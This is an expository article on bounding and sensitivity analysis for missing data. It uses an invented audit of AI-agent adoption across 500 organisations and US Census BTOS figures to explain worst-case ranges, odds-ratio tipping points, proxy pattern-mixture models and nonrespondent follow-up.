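The economist Charles Manski proposed this analysis in 1989. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) places it in the field of partial identification, which studies what data reveal about a quantity they cannot determine exactly. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that, for answers on a numbered scale, any other valid range calculated from the same data must contain the worst-case range. An auditor can therefore narrow the range only by adding information or assumptions.

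Known characteristics such as sector don't narrow the range by themselves. Between 30 and 80 of the 100 technology and finance organisations use agents, as do between 50 and 100 of the 400 in other sectors, so the total is again between 80 and 180. Dominitz and Manski (2024) prove the general result for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, and call weighting and imputation "useless" when the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't reply. Reweighting by sector moved the invented audit's estimate to 23.4% only because it added an assumption about the missed organisations.

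The bounds hold only if every recorded reading is correct. If ten of the 320 recorded non-users were actually users, the true rate could be as high as 38%. The bounds also cover only the target list. Adding the 25 private AI companies that the list omitted widens the range to 15% to 39% of 525 organisations. Such omissions can matter more than missed readings. When the Census Bureau analysed its Small Business Pulse Survey, the forerunner of BTOS, it found that gaps in coverage caused much more bias than nonresponse, and that even a 100% response rate would not have closed those gaps.

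### A survey that hears from a tenth of its sample

About 20,000 of every 200,000 businesses contacted for BTOS reply. Ignoring the survey's weights, its rate of 18% at the end of 2025 means that 3,600 of those 20,000 used AI. The rate among all the businesses contacted could therefore be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the 180,000 that did not reply used AI, to 91.8%, if all of them did.

The range has widened as fewer businesses have replied. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, reported an average response rate of about 16% between late 2023 and early 2024, which makes the range 84 points wide. For the round of AI questions that ended in February 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports about 117,000 replies and a response rate of around 10%, which makes it 90 points wide.

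These widths are slight overestimates. The Census Bureau assumes that a business is active unless it has evidence otherwise, even if the invitation never arrived (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026), so some "nonrespondents" may have closed. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* describes the same problem in a survey of finance chiefs, where 602 replies from a panel of about 2,500 gave a 24% response rate. Some of the panel had probably left their jobs. If only 1,500 were still in them, the rate would be 40% and the width would fall from 76 points to 60. An auditor should remove defunct organisations from the target list before calculating the share missed.

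Hardly anyone thinks that 92% of American businesses use AI. The 18% is informative because the Bureau weights the responses on the assumption that, within certain groups, businesses that reply use AI at the same rate as those that don't reply. It adjusts for nonresponse first within groups defined by state and size, then within groups defined by sector and size. This works if the assumption holds in those groups.

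That assumption seems reasonable for BTOS. The survey is voluntary, but most of its 24 questions concern matters such as performance, hiring and demand, so a business deciding whether to reply has little reason to think about AI. By contrast, DSIT's interviewers found that some non-users lost interest when the introduction mentioned AI.

The assumption could still fail. The U.S. Census Bureau's largest size class begins at 20 employees, so it treats a firm with 20 workers and a firm with 10,000 as interchangeable. The Bureau put AI use in May 2026 at 32% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and 37% for larger ones. Grouping these firms with smaller ones barely affects the national share of firms using AI, because so few firms are that large, but it matters more for an employment-weighted rate. A more serious worry is that managers too busy to fill in a form may also be too busy to try new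 software. If the nonrespondents' rate is within ten points of the respondents' rate, the true rate is between 9% and 27%.

The Bureau says it does not directly measure errors like this one, and its published margins cover only sampling error. The same assumption is harder to defend in an outside-in audit, because running agents on internal systems can itself make an organisation hard to measure.

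### Businesses that answer "do not know"

Allen reports that in the last four BTOS surveys of 2025, about 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" to the question about AI use. The Bureau includes these businesses in the total when it calculates the 18% rate, which has the same effect as counting them as noes.

Counting them all as users would raise the rate among respondents from 18% to about 28.5%. Leaving them out would give 18 out of 89.5, or about 20%. Bonney and colleagues made the same comparison for February 2024 and found that leaving them out raised the rate from 5.4% to 6.0%.

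How much this layer matters depends on what the auditor assumes about the first one. For all 200,000 businesses contacted, it raises the top of the range by only one percentage point, to about 93%. But if the auditor accepts the Bureau's weights, it is the main remaining uncertainty, and the rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28.5%.

The evidence suggests that businesses that answered "do not know" use AI at least as much as those that gave a definite answer. Bonney and colleagues found that they had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for AI users and 19 for non-users, and large firms use AI more. In the Bureau's test interviews, people in finance or accounting roles chose "do not know" when they were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans, which is more likely in a big company than a small one. If the "do not know" businesses do use AI at least as much as the others, the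 rate of AI use among respondents is between 20% and 28.5%.

This evidence has weaknesses. It dates from 2023 and 2024, when the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. Only about 3% of the firms that didn't know whether they used AI expected to use it six months later, about the same share as among firms that said no. The testers also found that people's most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI, so some of the "don't know" answers may reflect a confusing question rather than a poorly informed respondent.

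"Do not know" answers create more uncertainty when the auditor counts workers instead of firms. Firms that gave this answer about both current and future use made up 8% of firms in the 2024 data but 18.8% of employment. An auditor can treat ambiguous cases, such as a company that mentions only "intelligent assistants", the same way, by counting them first as noes and then as yeses.

### Narrowing the range one assumption at a time

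Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". An auditor can therefore start from the worst-case range and add assumptions in order, from easiest to hardest to defend. The table does this for the invented audit, where the true rate is 28%.

| Assumption about the missed organisations | Possible users among the 500 | Range |
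|---|---|---|
| None | 80 to 180 | 16% to 36% |
| They use agents at least as much as the measured ones | 100 to 180 | 20% to 36% |
| The same holds within each of the two sector groups | 117 to 180 | 23.4% to 36% |
| As above, and at most 40% of those outside technology and finance use agents | 117 to 150 | 23.4% to 30% |
| Within each sector group as above, and at most 69.4% of all missed organisations use agents | 117 to 149 | 23.4% to 29.9% |
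| Within each sector group as above, and at most 46.4% of all missed organisations use agents | 117 to 126 | 23.4% to 25.3% |

The second row assumes only that the missed organisations use agents at least as often as the others. At least 20 of the 100 missed organisations must then be users, so the true rate cannot be lower than the headline rate. Statisticians call this a monotone bound. The auditor can defend the assumption with the earlier comparison of known characteristics, in which the missed organisations were more likely to be in technology or finance and to advertise for AI engineers. The assumption would fail if organisations were missed mainly because they had little online presence and little technology of any kind. In the variant where only five of the 100 missed organisations use agents, the true rate is 17%, which is below the range.

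The third row applies the same assumption within each sector group. Under that assumption, at least 60% of the missed technology and finance organisations use agents, and at least a seventh of the others do. The lower end of the range becomes 23.4%, the same as the reweighted estimate, so the auditor can publish 23.4% as a minimum without claiming that it is the best estimate. Using the four groups that combine sector with job adverts would raise the minimum to 25%.

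The assumed direction of the bias is harder to defend for each group separately. An auditor might be confident that the missed banks are heavy users but not know whether the missed retailers are, since some retailers may be hard to measure only because their websites are broken. Applying the assumption to technology and finance alone gives a lower bound of 110 users, or 22%. The codes for how each organisation came to be missing can help the auditor decide where the assumption is plausible.

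#### Caps from outside sources

None of these assumptions about direction lowers the top of the range. To lower it, the auditor needs a reason from outside the audit to think that some of the missed organisations don't use agents.

Allen gives two figures that could serve as caps. In the November 2025 Survey of Business Uncertainty, 69.4% of firms used some form of AI and 46.4% used large language models, counting each firm equally regardless of size. Agents are a form of AI, so an auditor might assume that at most 69.4% of the missed organisations use agents. This assumption lowers the top of the range to 149 out of 500, or 29.9%.

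The lower figure, 46.4%, is too low a cap for the invented audit, where 60% of the missed organisations use agents. It looks like the better cap because today's agents run on large language models, but it would bring the top of the range down to 25.3% and leave a range less than two points wide that excludes the true rate. An auditor could have seen a warning sign, because 60% of measured organisations in technology and finance already use agents. An average for surveyed firms is weak evidence of the highest rate that a group of unusually heavy users might reach. The survey was also seven months old by the audit date of 30 June 2026.

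A cap that holds overall can also fail within a group. The 69.4% cap holds for the missed organisations as a whole but not for those in technology and finance, where 90% use agents. The row with the 40% cap avoids this problem by capping only the sectors that the auditor has some grounds to judge. Dominitz and Manski note that characteristics such as sector become useful when the auditor knows more about the missing members of some groups than of others.

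### Sampling error at both ends

The ranges so far include no sampling error, because the invented audit was meant to measure every organisation on its list. All the uncertainty comes from the 100 it missed. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a toy population of six. Three values are known (0.1, 0 and 0.2) and the other three could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The true average, 0.417, is within that range.

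If the auditor had drawn the 500 organisations at random from a register of 50,000 and wanted the rate for the whole register, the 16% and 36% ends of the range would be estimates, because a different sample would have given slightly different ends. Their standard errors would be about 1.6 and 2.1 percentage points.

*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) describes two intervals that the auditor can then report. The first contains the entire range with 95% probability and extends each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 12.8% to 40.2%. The second contains the true rate with 95% probability, which requires extending each end by only 1.645 standard errors and gives 13.3% to 39.5%.

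The interval for the true rate can be shorter because the true rate can't be near both ends of the range at once. If it is close to 36%, the interval will miss it only when the estimate of the upper end is too low. An error in the lower end, 20 points away, makes no difference. The auditor can therefore allow the whole 5% chance of error at the end closer to the true rate. Nobody knows which end that is, so the auditor allows 5% at each.

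The shortcut fails when the audit misses very few organisations. If none are missing, the range shrinks to a single figure that can be too high or too low, so an interval extending 1.645 standard errors on either side contains the true rate only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski correct this with a multiplier that depends on the width of the range relative to the sampling error. The multiplier is 1.645 for an audit that missed 100 of 500 organisations, about 1.75 for one that missed five, and 1.96 for one that missed none.

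Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's general result relied on an unstated condition. The estimate of the range's width has to become extremely precise as the width approaches zero. Worst-case bounds meet this condition because their width is the share missed, and a share close to zero varies little from one sample to the next. An auditor who builds a range from other assumptions should check the condition or use one of Stoye's alternatives.

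An auditor who writes that "the rate is somewhere in this interval" needs the interval for the true rate, while one who publishes the range itself, so that readers can apply their own assumptions, needs the interval for the whole range. In this example the two intervals differ by about half a point at each end, which is small next to the 20 points that come from missing data.

### Whether the range is too wide to use

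Statisticians have long complained that such ranges are too wide to be useful. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954. According to Manski, Cochran had decided by 1977 that the values it produced were too large to be of use. *Bounding MrP* (2026) suggests that political scientists neglect bounds for the same reason. Its own bounds, on estimates of local opinion from national surveys, were narrow. However, they deal with incomplete census tables, so they don't show that the range would be narrow for an audit that missed a fifth of its list.

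Manski's reply is that researchers with a wide range should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. The width shows how much a single estimate depends on assumptions. The invented audit's readings allow any rate from 16% to 36%, and choosing 20% requires an assumption about the 100 unmeasured organisations. An auditor can reasonably reject the possibility that all 100 use agents, but that is also an assumption. The auditor can write it down as a cap on how many do, say where it came from and narrow the range accordingly.

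Dominitz and Manski give an example from a 2024 poll of American voters by the New York Times and Siena College. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% favoured Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski's estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. If support for Trump was up to ten points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. The poll's apparent precision came almost entirely from assuming that people who didn't answer were like people who did.

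If readers insist on a single number, Dominitz and Manski show that the midpoint of the range has the smallest possible worst-case error from nonresponse. For the invented audit, the midpoint is 26%, which can't be wrong by more than 10 points, whereas the 20% headline rate could be 16 points too low. The midpoint is a cautious choice, but it isn't necessarily the most likely value. For BTOS it would be about 47%, which nobody should publish as an estimate of AI use.

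Manski has urged government agencies to report ranges. His *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse* explores the middle ground between making no assumptions and relying on weights. *Partial Identification of Mean Achievement in ILSA Studies* (2025) does something similar for pupils who don't take part in international school tests. It treats the usual nonresponse adjustment as one possible assumption among several, without arguing that the alternatives are better.

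A regulator can still answer some questions from a wide range. The highest possible rate for the invented list is 36%, so most organisations on it do not use agents, though at least 15% do. Neither conclusion requires any assumption about the missed organisations. The range does not establish whether more than a quarter of the list uses agents, because 25% lies inside it and the answer depends on how many of the 100 missed organisations use them.

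## Testing how different the missed organisations would have to be

The auditor can't find out how many of the 100 missed organisations use agents, but can calculate how different they would have to be from the measured ones to raise the rate above 25%. This is a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under a range of assumptions, whereas worst-case bounds show only the two extremes.

### One number for the difference

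The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the invented audit, 20% of measured organisations use agents, so their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 60% of the missed ones use agents, their odds are 60/40, or 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 6, which expresses the difference between the two groups as one number.

Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, use this ratio for patients whose results are missing, and call it the informative missingness odds ratio. They prefer it to a plain ratio of rates because it can never produce a rate above 100%. In technology and finance, where 60% of measured organisations use agents, doubling the rate for the missed ones would give 120%, while doubling the odds gives 75%.

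The auditor picks an odds ratio, works out the rate it implies for the missed organisations, and averages the two groups as before:

missed odds = odds ratio × measured odds

missed rate = missed odds / (1 + missed odds)

corrected rate = 0.8 × measured rate + 0.2 × missed rate

The last column of the table applies the same odds ratio to technology and finance and, separately, to the other sectors, then adds up the users.

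| Odds ratio | Missed organisations using agents | Corrected rate | Corrected rate, ratio applied within each sector group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 22.7% | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 26% | 28.6% |
| 6 | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 36% | 36% |

The top and bottom rows are the worst-case bounds. The corrected rate rises quickly at first and then flattens, so it changes more between ratios of 1 and 4 than between 4 and 10.

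A given odds ratio means something different in the last two columns. Half the missed organisations are in technology and finance, so sector alone makes them more likely to use agents. A ratio of 1 within each sector group corresponds to about 2.4 overall. The true ratios in the example are 6 in technology and finance and 2.6 elsewhere. An auditor who quotes an odds ratio therefore has to say whether it compares the missed organisations with all the measured ones or only with those in the same sector group.

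The ratio can also be read as the odds of being missing among those with the outcome, divided by the odds among those without it. *Participants' outcomes gone missing within a network of interventions* gives both readings. The invented audit missed 60 users and measured 80, and it missed 40 non-users and measured 320. The odds of being missed are 0.75 for users and 0.125 for non-users, so the ratio is again 6. An auditor may find it easier to judge how much harder agent users are to measure than to guess how many of the missed organisations use agents.

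### The tipping point

A tipping point is the smallest difference that would overturn a stated conclusion. Suppose a regulator wants to say that no more than a quarter of the list uses agents. A quarter is 125 organisations, and the audit has found 80 users, so the claim fails if more than 45 of the 100 missed organisations use agents. At 45, their odds of use would be 45/55, or 0.82. Dividing by 0.25, the odds among the organisations the audit reached, gives an odds ratio of about 3.3.

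Sector differences account for most of the gap between the ratio of 3.3 and 1. When the auditor applies the ratio within each sector group, the tipping point falls to about 1.5. When the auditor also groups organisations by whether they advertise for AI engineers, it falls to 1, because reweighting on both characteristics already gives 25%. The regulator's conclusion then holds only if the missed organisations use agents no more than similar measured ones.

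Drug trials often report tipping points that depend on more than one quantity. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way tipping-point analyses in the evoke and evoke+ trials, used to find combinations of departures from the original assumptions that would change the conclusion. The auditor can do the same with the two sector groups. If the ratio is 1 outside technology and finance, it has to reach 2.1 within them for the overall rate to reach 25%. If the missed organisations elsewhere have only half the odds of similar measured ones, perhaps because many are small firms with little technology, the ratio in technology and finance has to reach 3.1.

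If the 500 organisations were a random sample from a larger register, there would be an earlier tipping point, where the 95% confidence interval first includes 25%. This happens at a ratio of about 1.3 when the ratio is applied to all missed organisations together. Between 1.3 and 3.3, the best estimate would still support the regulator, but the interval would not rule out 25%.

### Where plausible ratios come from

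A tipping point is useful only with some idea of which ratios are realistic, and the easiest way to get one is to look at differences among the measured organisations. Within each sector group of the invented audit, the odds of using agents are six times as high for organisations that advertise for AI engineers as for those that don't. To produce a ratio of 6, an unrecorded characteristic would have to be just as strongly linked to agent use, and present in every missed organisation and no measured one.

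A more realistic benchmark is the odds ratio between missed and measured organisations that the auditor would have left uncorrected without the job adverts. In technology and finance, the adverts imply that 68% of the missed organisations use agents, against 60% of the measured ones, an odds ratio of 1.4. In other sectors the figures are 22% and 14%, a ratio of 1.7. One more hidden characteristic as important as job adverts would therefore be about enough to reach the tipping point of 1.5.

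Published surveys also provide a benchmark. The Census Bureau's AI use rates for May 2026, 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail, imply an odds ratio of about 4 between a sector that uses AI heavily and one that uses it lightly. A ratio much above 4 between missed and measured firms in the same sector would need an explanation. One possible explanation is that some banks hide their agents because the agents are valuable, and these banks could differ that much from their visible competitors. In the invented audit, the ratio within technology and finance is 6.

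An earlier audit that followed up the organisations it missed gives a closer estimate of the odds ratio between missed and measured organisations. Suppose last year's audit found agents at 15% of the organisations it first measured, and later telephone calls reached 30 of those it had missed, 12 of which used agents. The odds ratio is (12/18) / (15/85), or about 3.8. The organisations that never answered may differ still more, and a year's growth in agent use may have changed the ratio.

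The auditor can also use the codes for how each organisation went missing to choose the ratios. Higgins and colleagues recommend treating each reason for missing data separately, and sorting the reasons into categories before seeing the data. In the invented audit, the auditor might use a ratio of 1 for blocked, unreachable and excluded organisations, 4 for those whose agents would not be visible from outside, and one half for silent ones. Applying these ratios within each sector group gives 24.1%, barely above the 23.4% from reweighting, because the silent organisations cancel much of the increase.

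In *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to use the codes without choosing a ratio for each. They assume that only a share of the missing data is missing for reasons related to the outcome, and calculate bounds from that share. If the auditor treats the 15 unreachable and excluded organisations as typical of their sectors and assumes nothing about the other 85, the range for the invented audit is 16.8% to 33.8%, three percentage points narrower than the worst-case range.

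Experts can also supply a ratio, preferably without having to think in odds. Mavridis and White (2019), in *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, describe a trial arm where 40 patients recovered, 20 did not and 40 had no recorded result. If an expert believes that ten of the missing 40 recovered, the implied ratio is (10/30) / (40/20), or one sixth. The auditor can likewise ask people who know the sector how many of the 100 missed organisations probably use agents, and convert the answer to a ratio.

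Mavridis and White suggest asking experts for a range and treating it as a probability distribution. Suppose an expert puts the ratio for the invented audit at 3 and is 95% sure that it lies between 1 and 9, with uncertainty that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The corrected rate is then 24.6%, with a range of 20% to 29.8%. On this view, there is also a 44% chance that the ratio exceeds the tipping point of 3.3, which may be more useful to the regulator than the corrected rate.

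### Choosing the range after seeing the result

An auditor who has already calculated a tipping point of 3.3 can protect the conclusion by calling ratios above 3 implausible, and a critic can attack it by calling ratios up to 6 realistic. The readings fit both ranges equally well, so no one can tell from the audit that either person chose a range to get the result they wanted. A motivated auditor can also switch between the overall ratio and the ratio within sectors, whose tipping point is only 1.5.

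*Chronic Post-Surgical Pain at 3 Months After Breast Cancer Surgery* shows how weak a judgement of plausibility can be. The study reports that one predictor of chronic pain would hold unless the odds ratio for missingness exceeded 2.5, which it describes as "implausibly large". Two weaker predictors would lose their effect at an odds ratio of 1.5, which the study describes as unlikely because Little's test supported the assumption that data were missing at random. But Little's test checks only the observed values, so it cannot rule out a link between missingness and the unobserved ones.

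*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated example using questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health. A treatment's apparent benefit disappeared if non-respondents in the treated group were 7.2 points worse than predicted, and it lost statistical significance at about 4.7 points. Known differences between respondents and non-respondents were equivalent to 4 to 6 points. The tipping point was only a little beyond these known differences, and the study classed the result as sensitive.

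Before calculating the headline rate, an auditor can guard against hindsight by writing down the range, its source and the level at which it applies. If the range proves too narrow, the auditor can add a wider one and label it as added later. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest tipping points for cases where nobody can defend a range in advance.

### Limits on how unequal the chances can be

Instead of using an odds ratio to describe how the missed organisations differ, an auditor can judge from how the audit worked how unequal the organisations' chances of being measured could have been. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, need only a lower and an upper limit on those chances. They use inverse probability weighting to find the highest and lowest averages that any chances within the limits could produce. They applied the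 method to a sample of needles from a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

For a yes-or-no characteristic the calculation is short. Let *γ* be the upper limit divided by the lower. The rate is highest if every user had the lowest chance of being measured and every non-user the highest, so that each measured user counts *γ* times as much as each measured non-user:

highest odds = *γ* × headline odds

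lowest odds = headline odds / *γ*

Suppose no organisation in the invented audit was more than twice as likely to be measured as any other. The headline odds are 0.25, so the odds across the whole list lie between 0.125 and 0.5, and the rate lies between 11.1% and 33.3%. The audit actually measured 57% of the users and 89% of the non-users, a ratio of 1.56. Multiplying the headline odds by 1.56 gives 0.39, or a rate of 28%. The same two percentages give an odds ratio of 6, so a plausible range for one measure can't be used for the other.

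The lower end of 11.1% is impossible, because the auditor has already found 80 users among the 500 organisations, which is 16%. The calculation leaves out the 100 organisations known to be missing. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) tightens such bounds with facts like the response rate. If every organisation's chance of being measured is between 50% and 100%, each measured organisation stands for between one and two organisations, and these counts must add up to 500. Counting each user once gives 80 users, or 16%, and counting each twice gives 160, or 32%.

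A 50% minimum chance of being measured would be too high for technology and finance. The audit measured exactly half of the organisations there, so they would all need to have the same chance, and agent users could not be harder to measure than the rest. If the auditor lowers the minimum to 40% and makes the counts add up within each sector group, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 35%, which is not much better than the worst case.

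These limits are most useful to an auditor who has no complete target list, since the basic formula doesn't need the number of missed organisations. They suit audits where chance decides much of what is found, such as scans of servers that go on and offline. They are a poor fit for organisations that keep all their agents behind a login, because these have no chance of being measured and so no finite *γ* covers them.

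*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) narrows Aronow and Lee's range by assuming that the outcome's distribution has a certain shape, such as a symmetric one. Shape assumptions don't help with a yes-or-no outcome, but they could help with amounts, such as each organisation's spending on AI. Symmetry would be hard to defend, though, if a few organisations spend far more than the rest.

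### A stand-in for AI use

Some of what the auditor knows about every organisation predicts AI use. Proxy pattern-mixture models combine these predictors into one score, the proxy, and use the difference in scores between missed and measured organisations to estimate the difference in AI use. *Indices of non-ignorable selection bias for proportions estimated from non-probability samples* developed the version for rates. Its index, the headline rate minus the corrected rate, depends on a parameter from 0 to 1 that the paper calls "inestimable".

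Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, sets out the steps. The auditor fits a probit regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to the measured organisations and uses it to score every organisation on the list. The model imagines that each organisation also has an unseen, normally distributed inclination towards agents, and uses them if that inclination is above zero. Three quantities then determine the correction:

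- *d* is the average score of the missed organisations minus that of the measured ones, in standard deviations of the measured scores.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the unseen inclination among measured organisations.
- *φ* states how far being missed depends on AI use itself. At 0 it depends only on the score, so the data are missing at random. At 1 it depends only on AI use.

If the scores vary equally in both groups, the missed rate is:

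missed rate = Φ(*z* + *g* × *d*), where *g* = (*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*ρ*) / (*φρ* + 1 − *φ*)

Φ turns a position on the standard normal curve into a share, and *z* is the position that gives the measured rate. For a measured rate of 20%, *z* is −0.84. The multiplier *g* equals *ρ* when *φ* is 0 and 1/*ρ* when *φ* is 1.

Suppose the auditor builds a score from sector, size and job adverts, and the missed organisations average one standard deviation higher on it than the measured ones. The table gives the results for a useful score (correlation 0.5) and a weak one (correlation 0.2).

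| *φ* | Missed rate, *ρ* = 0.5 | Corrected rate, *ρ* = 0.5 | Implied odds ratio, *ρ* = 0.5 | Corrected rate, *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 23.3% | 2.3 | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 56.3% | 27.3% | 5.2 | 27.3% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 33.5% | 28 | 36.0% |

With the weak score, the highest corrected rate is the worst-case bound of 36%. *Applying Non-ignorable Missing Data Methods to U.S. Election Polling Data* (Andridge, 2022) reports the same pattern in a test where the true values were known. The test treated a survey of 19,800 people as the population and its smartphone users, about 80% of them, as the sample. For the share who had never married, which the known characteristics predicted well, the range was much narrower than the worst-case bounds. For low income among women, which they predicted poorly (a correlation of only 0.17), one end of the range was the worst-case bound.

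The middle row deserves suspicion. Andridge repeats earlier advice to use *φ* = 0.5 if a single estimate is needed, but at that value *g* is 1 whatever the correlation, so a score that barely predicts agent use gives the same 27.3% as one that predicts it well. An auditor who publishes that figure should also publish *ρ* and the ends of the range.

Because *φ* is hard to judge directly, Yiadom and Andridge (2024) translate it into odds ratios of nonresponse in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*. They found that values above 0.5 often imply unrealistic behaviour. In a US household survey, *φ* = 1 implied that about 75% of the people with the worst possible mental health score would not have reported it, which they considered extreme. In the invented audit, *φ* = 1 implies an overall odds ratio of 28, which few auditors would defend.

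Andridge's 2023 paper is the best evidence that the method can work on real data. It applied the model to the large Facebook and Census surveys that overstated US vaccination, using only age, gender, education, race and ethnicity. The model correctly identified the direction of the error in every wave. Its intervals always contained the official figure, while the surveys' own intervals did so only twice. The estimates at *φ* = 0.5 were close to the truth in every Facebook wave, but overcorrected the Census survey in the early waves. For vaccine hesitancy, which the same characteristics predicted less well, the intervals were about 30 to 40 percentage points wide.

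The index gave a more mixed result on the election polls in Andridge's 2022 slides. It detected that polls in Minnesota and Wisconsin understated support for Donald Trump in 2020, but did not detect the same error in Pennsylvania. The method can only extend a difference that the known characteristics already show. If the missed and measured organisations had the same scores, *d* would be zero and every value of *φ* would return the headline rate, however many agents the missed organisations had. The method is better than a bare odds ratio when the auditor has strong predictors for the whole list and the missed organisations visibly differ on them.

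### A parameter that the data cannot estimate

Critics can fairly object that all these methods depend on an odds ratio nobody can measure, since the auditor's readings are the same whether it is 1 or 10. A range of corrected rates can also be mistaken for a finding when it only restates the range of ratios that was assumed.

The usual reply is that an auditor who leaves the number out is still assuming a value for it. Mavridis and White write that any analysis of a study with missing data rests on an assumption about those data, even if it drops the missing cases. Any single figure an auditor could publish for the invented audit depends on an assumed odds ratio between all missed and all measured organisations.

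| Published rate | How the auditor obtained it | Odds ratio it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Counted missed organisations as non-users | 0 |
| 20% | Left missed organisations out | 1 |
| 23.4% | Reweighted by sector | 2.4 |
| 25% | Reweighted by sector and job adverts | 3.3 |
| 26% | Took the midpoint of the worst-case range | 4 |

The reply shows that the auditor has to choose a ratio, but it doesn't justify any particular value. A defender of reweighting could add that a ratio of 1 within groups has a justification that 2.7 lacks, because it follows from the claim that the known characteristics explain who was missed. That is a good reason to report the reweighted rate as a starting point, but a weaker reason to stop there when the auditor has grounds to believe that heavy users are hard to see, because the auditor then expects the true ratio to be above 1.

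An assumed value can be useful even if it is wrong. Boonstra, Little and colleagues (2021) found that a diagnostic of this kind tracked the true selection bias better than other diagnostics, even when the assumed dependence on the outcome was wrong. Some conclusions also hold for any reasonable value. Higgins and colleagues combined 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, in which treated patients were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on placebo. Assumed odds ratios of 2 and one half, in every combination across the two arms, kept that figure between 1.41 and 1.76. The worst-case assumption would have eliminated the benefit, but the researchers considered such extremes unlikely.

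The claim that no more than a quarter of the invented list uses agents is much easier to overturn, since a ratio of 1.5 within sectors is enough. An auditor who can't defend a particular ratio can publish that tipping point next to the ratios of 1.4 and 1.7 that job adverts alone would produce. Readers who know the missed organisations better can then judge whether the true ratio is above or below 1.5.

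## Measuring or modelling the missed organisations

An auditor can replace an assumed odds ratio with an estimated one by collecting new evidence about the missed organisations. The best evidence comes from taking readings for a random sample of them by a more laborious method, such as interviews. An auditor who can't do that can vary the audit's effort, use its record of repeated attempts or fit a statistical model, but these methods rely on stronger assumptions.

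### Following up a random sample

A survey office can draw a random sample of the people who didn't reply and follow up only with them, using a more expensive method that is more likely to get a response. In *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel trace this approach to a 1946 paper by the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz.

Suppose the auditor of the 500 organisations draws 25 of the 100 missed ones at random, interviews someone at each, and finds that 15 use agents. The estimated missed rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and the overall rate follows from the usual average:

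0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28

The standard error of the 60% is √(0.75 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 24), or 8.7 percentage points, where 0.75 is the share of the missed organisations that the auditor didn't sample. The missed organisations are a fifth of the list, so the standard error of the overall rate is 1.7 points and the 95% margin is about 3.4. The follow-up has replaced a bias of unknown size with this small sampling error.

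| Missed organisations followed up | Margin of error if 60% use agents (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 |
| 25 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Splitting the sample by sector makes the estimate more precise. If the auditor draws 13 organisations from technology and finance and 12 from the other sectors, the margin falls to about 2.7 points, because organisations within each group are more alike. The auditor can also save money by sampling groups at different rates, provided that every missed organisation has a known chance of selection and the auditor weights each reading by the inverse of that chance. This helps because large organisations cost more to pursue. In the business surveys that Thompson and colleagues studied, each further step in pursuing a large firm cost more than the last, except for the final attempt, while small firms got no personal contact.

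The auditor must choose the sample at random. Suppose the auditor instead emails all 100 missed organisations, and 25 reply, of which 8 use agents. The other 75 are still missing, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17.6% to 32.6%. The range is 15 points wide, even with the same number of replies, because the organisations chose whether to reply. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about small businesses that in effect opt in to a survey, and suggest following up only a random subsample. The US government's American Community Survey uses this design on a large scale. According to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the survey begins with posted questionnaires, then telephones households that haven't replied, and finally selects a subsample of those that still haven't.

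### When followed-up organisations refuse

If only 15 of the 25 organisations answer and 9 of them say they use agents, the other 10 could all be users or all be non-users, so between 9 and 19 of the 25 use agents. That puts the overall rate between 23.2% and 31.2% before sampling error, and between about 20% and 34% with it. The 15 answers still give an overall estimate of 28%, but only if the organisations that don't answer are as likely to use agents as those that do.

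The method is much weaker if most organisations refuse. Suppose three of the 25 answer, which is about the response rate the Census Bureau gets from businesses, and two of those three use agents. The range is then 17.6% to 35.2%, barely narrower than the worst-case range of 16% to 36%. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore follow up thoroughly with a few organisations rather than briefly with many.

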